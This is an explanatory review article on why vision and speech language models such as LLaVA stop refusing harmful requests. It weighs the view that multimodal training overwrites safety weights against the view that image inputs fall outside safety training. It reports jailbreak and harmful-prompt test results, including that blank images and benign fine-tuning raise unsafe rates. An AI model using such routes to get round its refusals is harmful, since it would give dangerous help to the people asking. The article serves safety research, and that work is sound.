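# Why multimodal models lose safety: overwritten weights or unfamiliar inputs

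## How a language model is given images or speech, and how its safety can be lost

A multimodal language model accepts images, speech or video as well as text. Developers usually build one by taking a finished text-only model, known as the backbone, attaching a component that processes images or sound, and training the combination on images or recordings paired with text. This last step is called multimodal training. The backbone has usually already had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon.

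Language models often stop refusing harmful requests once they are extended to take images or speech. *MMAligner* (2026) tested four openly available models on the same harmful requests in two versions, one in plain text and one combining text with an image. The average refusal rate was 31.61 percentage points lower for the versions with an image, and two of the models, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5% of them. The drop probably did not occur because the image versions were vaguer about the harm, since two other models that compared the versions, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, judged that nearly all the pairs shared the same intent.

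### Weights, embeddings and activations

A language model does arithmetic in a series of layers. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The model splits incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of a few thousand numbers that represents the token. Each layer then turns the lists it receives into new lists, called hidden activations or hidden states, which change with the input. From the last layer's activations, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

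Safety training changes a model's weights so that the activations produced by a harmful request lead to a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the backbone on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) also lists red teaming, in which testers look for prompts that still produce harmful answers. The model learns to refuse the requests in the training set and others that resemble them closely enough, rather than looking up a list of forbidden topics.

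Those requests have mostly been text, partly because a text-only backbone can take nothing else when developers train it, and partly because multimodal safety data are scarce. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that multimodal examples for safety training take far more human effort to collect than text does, especially for audio, speech and video. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, described such multimodal collections as "largely missing". Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, released VLGuard, by their account the first public safety dataset for vision-language models, with only 2,000 training images. The mainstream recipes for multimodal training add no safety stage, so, as Xu and colleagues observe, a model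 built with them gets most of its safety from what the backbone learned on text.

### One image, from pixels to answer

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is the usual example because its design is simple and much of the safety research uses it. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of people loading luggage into a car and asks what kind of vehicle it is.

The photograph goes first to the encoder, a separate network that turns raw input into vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA-1.5, the version most studies use, has an encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into 576 squares and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square. The backbone cannot use these vectors directly, because its word embeddings have 4,096 numbers each and those numbers represent different things.

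The projector is a small trained network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the backbone can process in place of word embeddings. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the projector in LLaVA-1.5 has two layers, the first going from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and the second from 4,096 to 4,096. The backbone in that set-up is Vicuna 1.5, a chat model with about 7 billion weights.

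The 576 projected vectors then join the embeddings of the user's question in the input sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, where the image vectors sit in the context like any other token embeddings. Layer by layer, the activations at the word positions take up information from the image positions, and the backbone generates its answer one token at a time. Speech models of this type work the same way but use an audio encoder, which produces vectors for short stretches of sound.

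Word embeddings come from a fixed list with one entry per token. The projector's output has the right length, but it need not match, or even lie near, any entry on the list. This difference matters a good deal for safety because text-only safety training used only combinations of those entries.

### The two training stages

A new projector starts with random weights, so at first it feeds the backbone noise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), who introduced LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, therefore trained the projector alone first. They froze the encoder and the backbone (held their weights fixed) and used 595,000 captioned pictures to adjust the projector so that the backbone, given a projected picture, became more likely to produce its caption. They liken the result to a tokenizer for images that is compatible with the frozen backbone.

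The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains the projector and the backbone together while the encoder stays frozen. The chatbot version was trained on 158,000 instructions and answers about pictures, which a text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions and the coordinates of the objects shown. Only the answers count towards the training score, so training adjusts the backbone's weights to produce full and relevant answers. Hardly any of this training teaches the model to refuse, because harmless questions about photographs give it no reason to and, as Xu and colleagues note, data of this kind contain few harmful samples.

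*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the original single-layer projector with the two-layer one. The first training stage used 558,000 samples and took about six hours on eight graphics processors. The second used 665,000 samples and took about 20 hours on the same number of processors.

*V-GIFT* (2026) still describes the two-stage recipe as common practice, though it notes that some newer models also train the encoder in the second stage. But the backbone now gets more training. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers first train only the projector, on 67 billion tokens. They then unfreeze every component and train on about a trillion tokens, including text-only data to keep the backbone's language abilities strong, followed by about a trillion more with longer inputs. This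 gives the backbone's weights far more opportunity to change than LLaVA's had.

### Four designs

LLaVA's training changes the backbone, but some developers leave theirs unchanged, so researchers can compare the two kinds of model. Most of the evidence comes from four designs.

A frozen backbone with a projector keeps all its original weights unchanged during multimodal training, so any new processing has to happen before the input reaches it. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this design. In front of the projector, it adds a network called the Q-Former, which condenses each image into 32 vectors. Freezing the backbone saved computation and guarded against catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier skills when later training overwrites the weights that held them.

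Gated cross-attention inserts new layers between the backbone's own. These layers add image information through a learned gate, without putting the image into the sequence of words. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) kept the backbone's layers frozen and started every gate at zero, so that at the start of training the model behaved exactly as the backbone did.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains two small matrices whose product is added to the original weight matrix, which stays fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised it in *LoRA* to reduce the computing resources needed for training; on GPT-3 it cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. For questions about safety, LoRA belongs with the designs that change the backbone, because the backbone computes with the original weights and the addition together, even though the original weights remain unchanged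 on disk. A developer can also merge the two into one matrix.

Full fine-tuning, as in LLaVA's second stage, trains all of the backbone's weights.

| Design | Which weights move | Where the image enters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone with projector | The projector and any network in front of it; none in the backbone | In the input sequence, with the word embeddings | BLIP-2 |
| Gated cross-attention | The inserted layers and the network that feeds them; none of the backbone's original weights | Inside the backbone, at the inserted layers | Flamingo |
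| LoRA | The small added matrices, usually with the projector | In the input sequence | MiniGPT-v2 |
| Full fine-tuning | The projector and the whole backbone | In the input sequence | LLaVA-1.5 |

Developers moved away from frozen backbones to improve performance. *VILA* (2023) compared the options on four image tasks. The average score was 13.4 with the backbone frozen throughout and 66.8 when it was trained during instruction tuning. Training it in the preceding stage as well did not change the 66.8, but it raised the score with four worked examples in the prompt from 57.6 to 68.8. A developer who freezes the backbone for safety may therefore lose considerable ability.

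### The unsafe rate

Researchers measure safety by sending a model a set of harmful requests and counting how many it answers instead of refusing. The share it answers is the unsafe rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. There are two common ways to decide what counts as an answer.

Replies can be scored for safety by searching each one for stock refusal phrases ("I'm sorry", "I cannot") and counting every reply without one as unsafe. Zong and colleagues obtained their main results this way. The other method, which takes more computation, uses a judge model, a second language model that reads each reply and classifies it as harmful or not. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained for content safety. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language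 Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) used a general chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The two methods can disagree about the same reply. Pantazopoulos and colleagues, who labelled 1,800 replies by hand, give the example of a question about how to screen job candidates by race, which a model may answer with measures against discrimination. They label such a reply neutral, but a keyword search would score it as unsafe because it contains no refusal phrase. The search would also score a reply as safe if it apologised and then complied. Zong and colleagues rescored their replies with a judge model because of mistakes like these. Human labels are also imperfect. On a sample of 100 replies, agreement between the labellers was 0.674, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance.

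For these reasons, two equally safe models may have unsafe rates of 50% in one paper and 30% in another. Comparisons within a single paper, using the same requests and scoring method, are much more reliable.

A model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero, so Lee and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama-2 Chat 7B, the backbone in their main experiment, refused 68% of these questions before any multimodal training.

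### Two accounts of the loss

On the weight-forgetting account, multimodal training changes the backbone's weights and so erases part of its safety training. The model should then be less safe on plain text too, because the altered weights process every input.

The out-of-distribution explanation is that images and speech put the model in internal states that safety training did not cover, regardless of any changes to its weights. If so, the same model should refuse a harmful request in plain text but answer it when the request includes an image.

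Zong et al. and Pantazopoulos et al. argue that the loss of safety comes from forgetting, while Liu et al. (UC Davis and Amazon) and Xu et al. attribute it to unfamiliar inputs. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) puts the second view bluntly, arguing that the backbone has all the safety knowledge it needs, but the signs of danger in an image weaken as they pass through the layers. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) connects the problem to the older idea of "mismatched generalization", in which a model's abilities can extend to kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. Both accounts could be true of the same model, in which case the open question is how much of the loss each explains.

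If forgetting is the main cause, developers should protect the weights. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest replaying earlier training examples during multimodal training, or confining the changes for vision to a small, separate set of weights. Freezing the whole backbone would be the most extreme way to do this. If unfamiliar inputs are the main cause, freezing the backbone won't prevent the loss of safety, and developers have to include harmful images and recordings in safety training. They could also make the new inputs more like those that safety training already covers. Yang and colleagues try to do this by changing the first training stage so that projected images are closer to the word embeddings.

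Some remedies would help whether the cause is overwritten weights or unfamiliar inputs. Zong and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to forgetting, and their remedy is further training on pictures paired with safe answers. This training both restores refusals and extends them to images, so its success is little evidence for either diagnosis. But the diagnosis matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to freeze a backbone and accept the weaker performance that *VILA* measured. If the out-of-distribution account is correct, the frozen model will still answer harmful requests whenever an image accompanies them.

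## The case that multimodal training overwrites safety

The weights that lead a backbone to refuse harmful requests also help it describe photographs and answer questions, so training it for one purpose can disturb the other. According to the weight-forgetting account, this overlap causes the loss of safety. Pantazopoulos and colleagues treat refusing as one of the many tasks a backbone has learned. They think a model probably forgets how to do it during later training, especially when it is learning to use a new kind of input at the same time. Lee and colleagues argue that this happens even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

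### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Researchers knew of the problem in text-only models first. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the model's original weights. Each training example i has a system prompt sᵢ (the developer's standing instructions), a user's message uᵢ and a sample answer aᵢ. The sum shrinks as the model gives the sample answers a higher probability. For each batch of examples, training computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the sum, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum.

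If every training example is a helpful answer to a harmless question, the training loss doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests. Training therefore doesn't penalize a change that makes the model readier to answer anything, even if the model stops refusing requests for help with weapons. It also encourages such a change somewhat, because every sample answer complies with the request.

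Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on three ordinary datasets, for one pass each at the officially recommended settings. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score every reply for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies that scored 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after training on Dolly, both text instruction datasets. For the third run, they attached an image encoder and trained on LLaVA's image-based instruction data, and the share rose from 0% to 18.8%. Training on images therefore did only slightly more damage than training on text, which suggests that much of the harm comes from further training of any kind.

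They suggested two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. They also found that larger steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, as one would expect if the damage depends on how far the weights move.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measured how much of each fine-tuning update to text models lay along the directions in weight space that matter most for safe behaviour. In full fine-tuning, this overlap was high for openly harmful datasets and for some harmless-looking ones that also damage safety, and much lower for ordinary benign data.

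However, low overlap with harmful training does not guarantee safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, using larger steps and more passes than Qi and colleagues had. The model's unsafe rate rose from 6.2% to about 76%. When they instead chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, the unsafe rate still reached 52.7%.

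### The same text for backbone and descendant

Zong and colleagues ran the most direct test of the weight-forgetting account. They gave the same text, with no image, to a backbone and to the multimodal model built from it, so any difference in the answers should come from the weights. They used 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench, both unmodified and with a short jailbreak instruction added. From XSTest they used 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming. The figures below are percentages of requests answered, before and after multimodal training.

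| Backbone → multimodal model | AdvBench | AdvBench with jailbreak | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28 → 6.45 | 69.42 → 78.27 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.38 → 2.12 | 49.81 → 74.23 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0 → 19.04 | 7.5 → 22.5 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

Every figure rose, but by very different amounts. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about 16 more of 500 plain AdvBench requests than Vicuna did, and still refused about 94%. *MMAligner*, using different requests, found that a LLaVA model refused fewer than 5% when an image was involved, so forgetting on this scale is unlikely to fully explain LLaVA's loss of safety.

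The 19-point rise for MiniGPT-v2 is much larger, though the comparison may be less controlled. Zong and colleagues used each model's default system prompt if it had one and a generic prompt otherwise, so the two models may have received different instructions along with the same request.

Some of the training data were also harmful. Zong and colleagues ran LLaVA's set through Llama Guard, which flagged 247 samples, including explicit sexual material, insults to particular religions, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. Much of the text in such collections comes from other language models, and the new model learns their mistakes. Zong and colleagues think the flagged samples contributed significantly to the loss of safety, but retraining without them restored only part of it.

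### Training on filtered data

To rule out harmful samples as a possible cause, Lee and colleagues checked all the questions and answers in LLaVA's training data with Llama Guard 3 and all the images with a detector for explicit pictures. They discarded every example that either tool flagged, then trained Llama-2 Chat 7B on the rest, following the LLaVA-1.5 recipe.

The unsafe rate on text, averaged over two test sets, rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. It rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, a collection based on jailbreak attempts, and from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests. The average is much closer to the WildJailbreak result, but the SorryBench result is probably the better guide to what happens when somebody simply asks for something harmful. An appendix gives 58.6% for what appears to be the same fully trained model, so the average may be uncertain by a few points,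 which is small compared with the 44-point rise.

Lee and colleagues tested the model every 400 training steps and found that it became less safe on text as training went on. But its average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4 both before and after training. If multimodal training had damaged the backbone indiscriminately, that score should have fallen too.

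The researchers also gave harmful questions to the original backbone and the multimodal version and compared their hidden states at the last text position, layer by layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The earliest layers scored close to 1 and the deepest about 0.2. Layers 6 to 14, which earlier work on text models had identified as important for recognising and refusing harmful requests, scored about 0.5. Similarity in those layers was already fairly low early in training, and similarity dropped further as training continued.

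These measurements fit the weight-forgetting account but are weak evidence for it. Small differences in early layers build up in later ones, so we should expect low similarity deep in the network after almost any training. The comparison also used only harmful questions, and similarity might have fallen just as much on harmless ones. Freezing layers 6 to 14 during training is a better test, and it reduced the loss of safety but didn't prevent it.

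### When "text only" includes a blank picture

Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared three multimodal models with their backbones: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked each model 40 questions on prohibited subjects such as fraud and privacy violations, first without a jailbreak prompt and then with each of four known ones. All three multimodal models gave harmful answers more often than their backbones did. LLaVA's rate was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the plain questions, a difference of two or three answers, and 27.5 points higher with the jailbreak prompts.

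Hand labelling makes their scores more reliable than most, but every question to the multimodal models came with either a relevant photograph or an all-white picture meant to stand in for text alone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try removing the image completely. A white picture still adds many image vectors to the input. The comparison therefore changes both the weights and the input, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to forgetting.

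In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a white picture to requests that never mentioned an image. The picture clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of 22 model settings, making refusal more likely in ten and less likely in seven. One of those seven used the LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had retrained on cleaned data. It refused 61.8% of harmful requests sent as text and 29.3% of the same requests with the white picture attached. An effect of that size could produce the whole gap that Pantazopoulos and colleagues found between LLaVA and Vicuna, even without any forgetting.

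Zong and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the image out, but that may create a milder one, because a prompt without a picture may be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly with pictures. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pictures in a visual question-answering test with written descriptions, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.29% to 72.30%. Adding pictures generated from those descriptions raised it to 84.36%. On exam questions that need no picture, though, adding a generated one raised LLaVA's score only from 39.77% to 40.05%, while Vicuna scored 53.87%. The missing picture explained almost none of the gap between the two models, so the changed weights are the likelier cause. None of these studies ran the equivalent check on refusals.

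Text-only tests can also miss damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) used LoRA to train a multimodal model on harmful image data. When the matrices LoRA added were small, the model's misalignment score after training was 1.19 on text and 39.12 on questions with images. The score had been near zero before, so the change in weights caused harm that showed up almost entirely when an image was present. Ordinary multimodal training is far milder, but this result suggests that Zong and colleagues' figures may underestimate the effect of the new weights.

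### Scoring and weak backbones

Zong and colleagues also rescored their AdvBench replies with Llama Guard instead of searching for refusal phrases. In the 7B pair, the share of replies flagged as unsafe rose from 2.50% for the backbone to 6.92% for the multimodal model, a slightly larger rise than the phrase search had found. For MiniGPT-v2 it rose from 2.12% to 12.50%, a smaller rise than the phrase search had found. In the 13B pair it went from 0.19% to 0.38%, or roughly from one reply to two, and on the unsafe XSTest questions it was 1% for both 13B models.

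The evidence that LLaVA-1.5-13B forgot anything about plain harmful requests depends heavily on the scoring method. With the jailbreak instruction, the rate still rises, from 65.38% to 82.14%. Zong and colleagues prefer the phrase search because Llama Guard misses some harmful replies, such as a fake product review that it labeled safe.

A further objection is that some of these backbones had little safety training to forget. According to Pantazopoulos and colleagues, Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, with inappropriate content filtered out. It learned to refuse mainly by imitating those conversations, and it answered 69.42% of harmful requests accompanied by the jailbreak instruction before anyone attached an image encoder. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also found no comprehensive safety evaluation in the published details of Qwen-Chat's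 development.

Llama-2-Chat is a better test case than Vicuna because Meta trained it extensively to refuse. In Zong and colleagues' comparison, it had the largest losses on plain requests. The weight-forgetting account would predict this, since a backbone with more safety training has more of it to lose. Results for Vicuna may therefore understate the risk to a carefully trained model.

### A general rise in compliance

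Multimodal training might make a model more willing to comply with all requests without weakening its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zong and colleagues' XSTest results are consistent with this, because all three multimodal models answered more of both the harmless and the unsafe questions.

Zhang and colleagues use a measure that separates the two possibilities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

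H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns each share into a position on the normal curve. d′ falls if the model gets worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but stays about the same if the model only becomes less inclined to refuse, because both terms then fall together.

For the XSTest figures in the table, the formula gives 1.95 for Vicuna-7B and 1.98 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It gives 2.28 and 2.33 for the 13B models, and 2.36 and 2.19 for Llama-2-Chat and MiniGPT-v2. With 450 questions in the test, differences this small could easily be chance. On this evidence, multimodal training made the models less ready to refuse but barely changed their ability to recognise harm.

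Lee and colleagues' results are mixed. Llama-2 Chat's refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 68% to 19.6%, which again looks like a general rise in compliance. But a general rise in compliance can't explain their repeat of the experiment with Vicuna, in which the unsafe rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while refusals of harmless questions barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%.

But Zong and colleagues report a quite different result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same backbone and nearly the same training. Judging from their figures, refusals of the harmless questions fell from 26% to 8.8%. The two papers also report different refusal rates for Llama-2 Chat before any multimodal training, 68% in one and 31.6% in the other. Until somebody explains these discrepancies, the Vicuna result is weak evidence of a loss specific to safety.

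A model that has become more willing to answer everything is still less safe, and the cause is still a change in its weights. But "forgetting" may be the wrong word for this change, and the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Qi and colleagues proposed may describe it better.

### Erased or overridden

Guo and colleagues' text-only experiments also suggest that "erased" is too strong. They examined which words each layer was leading towards after the benign fine-tuning. Scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, as before, but scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Ten safety examples were then enough to bring the unsafe rate back to 0%. A model that had truly lost its safety training would presumably need more. But the ten examples may have taught the model to refuse anything that sounded risky, which their later general-ability tests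 would not reveal.

Ordinary knowledge seems to behave similarly. Lee and colleagues found no overall loss of general ability, but their backbone was Llama-2 Chat. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 48.55% to 36.52% after it was turned into LLaVA. Kim and colleagues trained a small add-on module on 2,000 exam questions while keeping all of LLaVA's weights fixed, and LLaVA's score on their exam suite rose from 39.77% to 62.23%. The module may have added some ability to answer such questions, but much of the knowledge was probably in LLaVA's weights all along.

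If refusals survive in the same way, the weight-forgetting account needs only a small revision. Changing the weights would still make the model less safe on text, and protecting them would still help, but safety should be easier to restore than the word "forgetting" implies.

All the multimodal models in Zong, Lee and Pantazopoulos's comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of newer models, Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97.1% of harmful text requests and Qwen3.8-27B refused 98.6%, although the second also refused 81.4% of harmless ones. Long training on images evidently doesn't have to leave a model unsafe on text. But these rates can't show whether the newer models forgot less or had their refusals restored, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the backbones and developers may have added safety training later.

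## The case that images and speech fall outside safety training

LLaVA refuses most harmful requests in plain text but often answers them once an image is involved. The out-of-distribution account holds that the model keeps most of its ability to refuse, but that images put it into internal states that do not trigger it. Liu and colleagues, at UC Davis and Amazon, argue that safety training shaped the backbone's behaviour on text activations and that its effects do not carry over to the activations an image produces. Yang and colleagues, at UCLA, link the loss of safety to the distance between image and text vectors. Xu and colleagues locate the problem in the layers where refusals begin.

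The idea of mismatched generalization comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which showed that GPT-4 could read a harmful request encoded in Base64 but did not refuse it, presumably because its safety training had included nothing similar.

### How image vectors differ from word embeddings

Word embeddings come from a fixed table, whereas a projected image vector can lie anywhere in the same space. *Ovis* (2024) tries to reduce this mismatch by giving images their own table of "visual words" and describing each patch by its probabilities over that table. LLaVA and most similar models use the projector's output directly.

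Yang and colleagues found that in a LoRA-trained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another.

The backbone also processes images and text differently. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) took activations from layers 2 to 4 of PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model, and pasted them over the activations in layers 15 to 17. Doing this at the image positions barely changed the model's predictions (a divergence of 0.20, where 0 means no change), but doing it at the text positions produced a divergence of 34.23. The model evidently builds up the meaning of words layer by layer, whereas image vectors already carry most of their meaning when they enter the model and change little until the late layers.

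Safety training taught the backbone to refuse when text produced certain activations. Adding an image changes those activations even if the words stay the same, because later positions take in information from the image positions. The change reaches the last input position, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. If the activation there is far enough from those that safety training linked to refusals, the model may answer instead of refusing. This can happen without any change to the backbone's weights. But neural networks often work on inputs somewhat unlike their training data, so the mechanism shows only that refusals could fail.

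### One model, with and without a picture

Liu and colleagues tested whether they fail. Their main test set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful requests with harmless photographs, and each request makes sense without its photograph. They sent the requests alone, with a written caption, with the photograph, with a blank image, and with the photograph degraded by random noise. A second set paired 330 jailbreak prompts from the JailbreakLLMs collection with ordinary photographs. ShareGPT4V, the third model below, has LLaVA's design but was trained on more detailed captions. The figures are unsafe rates in percent.

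| Model and test set | Request alone | Caption | Photograph | Blank image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 1.91 | 5.52 | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 0.68 | 1.25 | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 4.13 | 5.32 | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, JailbreakLLMs | 12.73 | 4.85 | 21.52 | 23.94 | 25.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, JailbreakLLMs | 3.03 | 1.82 | 12.42 | 16.29 | 14.77 |
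| ShareGPT4V, JailbreakLLMs | 10.23 | 8.33 | 19.32 | 23.86 | 24.24 |

The blank image reduced safety nearly as much as the photograph in the 7B model, and more than the photograph in the 13B model. The content of the photographs can therefore explain little of the effect. A text description of the scene also made little difference on VLSafe, so the loss of safety seems to come from having any image in the input.

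On the jailbreak prompts, adding the photograph raised the unsafe rate by only about 9 points in each model. It isn't clear why the effect was so much smaller. These prompts already worked more often with text alone, but even in the 7B model 87% of them failed, so the unsafe rate could have risen much further.

Liu and colleagues also recorded the final layer's output at the last input position for every version of every request. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot these vectors in two dimensions. Requests with any kind of image formed one cluster and text-only requests formed another. The clusters were further apart on VLSafe, where images also weakened safety more, as the out-of-distribution account would predict.

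Blank images don't have this effect on every model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a white image made some models refuse more, so an unfamiliar activation can apparently lead a model either to refuse or to answer.

### Moving the activations back

If the shift causes the loss, then undoing it should bring refusals back. Liu and colleagues assume that the activation for a request with an image is an ideal activation h*, which contains the useful visual information, plus an unwanted shift. They estimate the shift by comparing the request accompanied by a meaningless image with the request alone, which gives the correction:

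h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here h_o is the activation for the original request and image, h_t the activation for the text alone, and h_c the activation for the text with a meaningless image. The number α sets the strength of the correction. (A later equation in the paper subtracts the difference instead of adding it, which would push the activation further from text and is presumably a slip.)

The sample-level version computes h_t − h_c separately for each request. The dataset-level version collects these differences over a set of example requests and uses their main direction of variation for every input. Both versions adjust the activations at the last position in all layers, without further training.

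The sample-level correction cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the 1.91% for text alone, and the dataset-level version cut it to 5.41%. In the 13B model, the rate fell from 31.80% to 0.79% with the sample-level version and 4.95% with the dataset-level one. A direction that Liu and colleagues extracted from VLSafe alone also lowered the 7B model's unsafe rate on the jailbreak prompts, from 21.52% to 6.06%. An α of about 1 worked best, and much higher values often made the answers less useful.

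This is good evidence that LLaVA's weights can still produce refusals, but weaker evidence that the difference between images and text prevents them. The model is about to refuse when a harmful request arrives as text, but is often about to answer when the same request comes with a blank image. So h_t − h_c contains the difference between refusing and answering as well as any general difference between text and images, and adding it might work simply by pushing the model towards refusal. In the blank-image test, the correction is close to circular because if the meaningless image is also blank, h_o equals h_c, and with α at 1 the formula just returns the text-only activation.

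If the correction only pushed the model towards refusal, it should also spoil ordinary answers, and it mostly didn't. With the sample-level version, the 7B model's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.03 to 66.14. But science questions are nothing like harmful requests, so a model could refuse many more borderline questions without scoring lower on ScienceQA.

The correction also did much less when Yang and colleagues tried it on HADES, a collection of 750 harmful prompts, with matching pictures from a web search. It lowered the unsafe rate of their LoRA-trained LLaVA from 68.3% to 53.1%. The text-only Vicuna's rate was 26.1%, so the correction closed about 36% of the gap between the two models. The dataset-level version had closed about 94% of the corresponding gap in Liu and colleagues' test. The studies used different requests, judge models and versions of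 LLaVA, so it is hard to know which difference mattered.

The correction raised the unsafe rate from 59.0% to 62.8% on FigStep, a test that puts the harmful request inside the picture as printed words. The accompanying text is harmless, so the text-only activation contains no refusal to restore.

### The layers where refusals begin

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues also tested the original backbones. They collected 20,531 images of pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives, and used a multimodal model to write a caption for each. They asked three multimodal models to describe the harmful content of either the image or its caption, and gave the captions to the three backbones as well.

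On average across the seven subjects, Qwen-7B-Chat refused 75.9% of the captions, and Qwen-VL-Chat, the multimodal model built from it, refused 74.6% of the captions but only 4.6% of the images. LLaVA-1.6's Mistral backbone refused an average of 33.8% of the captions, while LLaVA-1.6 refused 33.0% of the captions and 0.9% of the images. If these figures are right, multimodal training barely reduced the models' refusals on text. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found Qwen-VL-Chat less safe than its backbone, but they always included a picture, so their result is compatible with these figures.

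The choice of task probably exaggerates the effect of images. Describing a photograph of a cigarette or a knife is hardly dangerous, and multimodal training teaches models to do it, so some of the missing refusals may not be safety failures in the ordinary sense.

To find where refusals begin, Xu and colleagues told the models to answer harmful inputs with "Sorry but I cannot" and then worked out which next word each layer was leading towards. For layer j and possible word x they calculated:

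D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)]

P_j(x) is the probability that the word would have if the model produced its answer directly from layer j. They define the safety mechanism as switching on at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gains more than any other word. Hiding the harmful words from the model in those layers reduced refusals more than hiding them in other layers, which suggests that the mechanism does operate there.

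In the same layers, an image's average activation was not very similar to its caption's. When Xu and colleagues added the caption's average activation to every image position, the models refused more of the images, especially when the addition was in the layers where refusals begin, so those layers evidently still work. But the added activation also effectively gives the model the caption's content, so it might have prompted a refusal even if the image had contributed nothing.

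Their text-guided alignment is a more convincing test because it changes how the model learns to process images. For each training image, one model writes a caption and another retrieves a related text from a large collection. The model in training receives the retrieved text, the image and an instruction. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training then minimises the following quantity, added up over all layers:

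−cos(I_j, C_j) + log(1 + exp[−(cos(I_j, C_j) − cos(R_j, C_j))])

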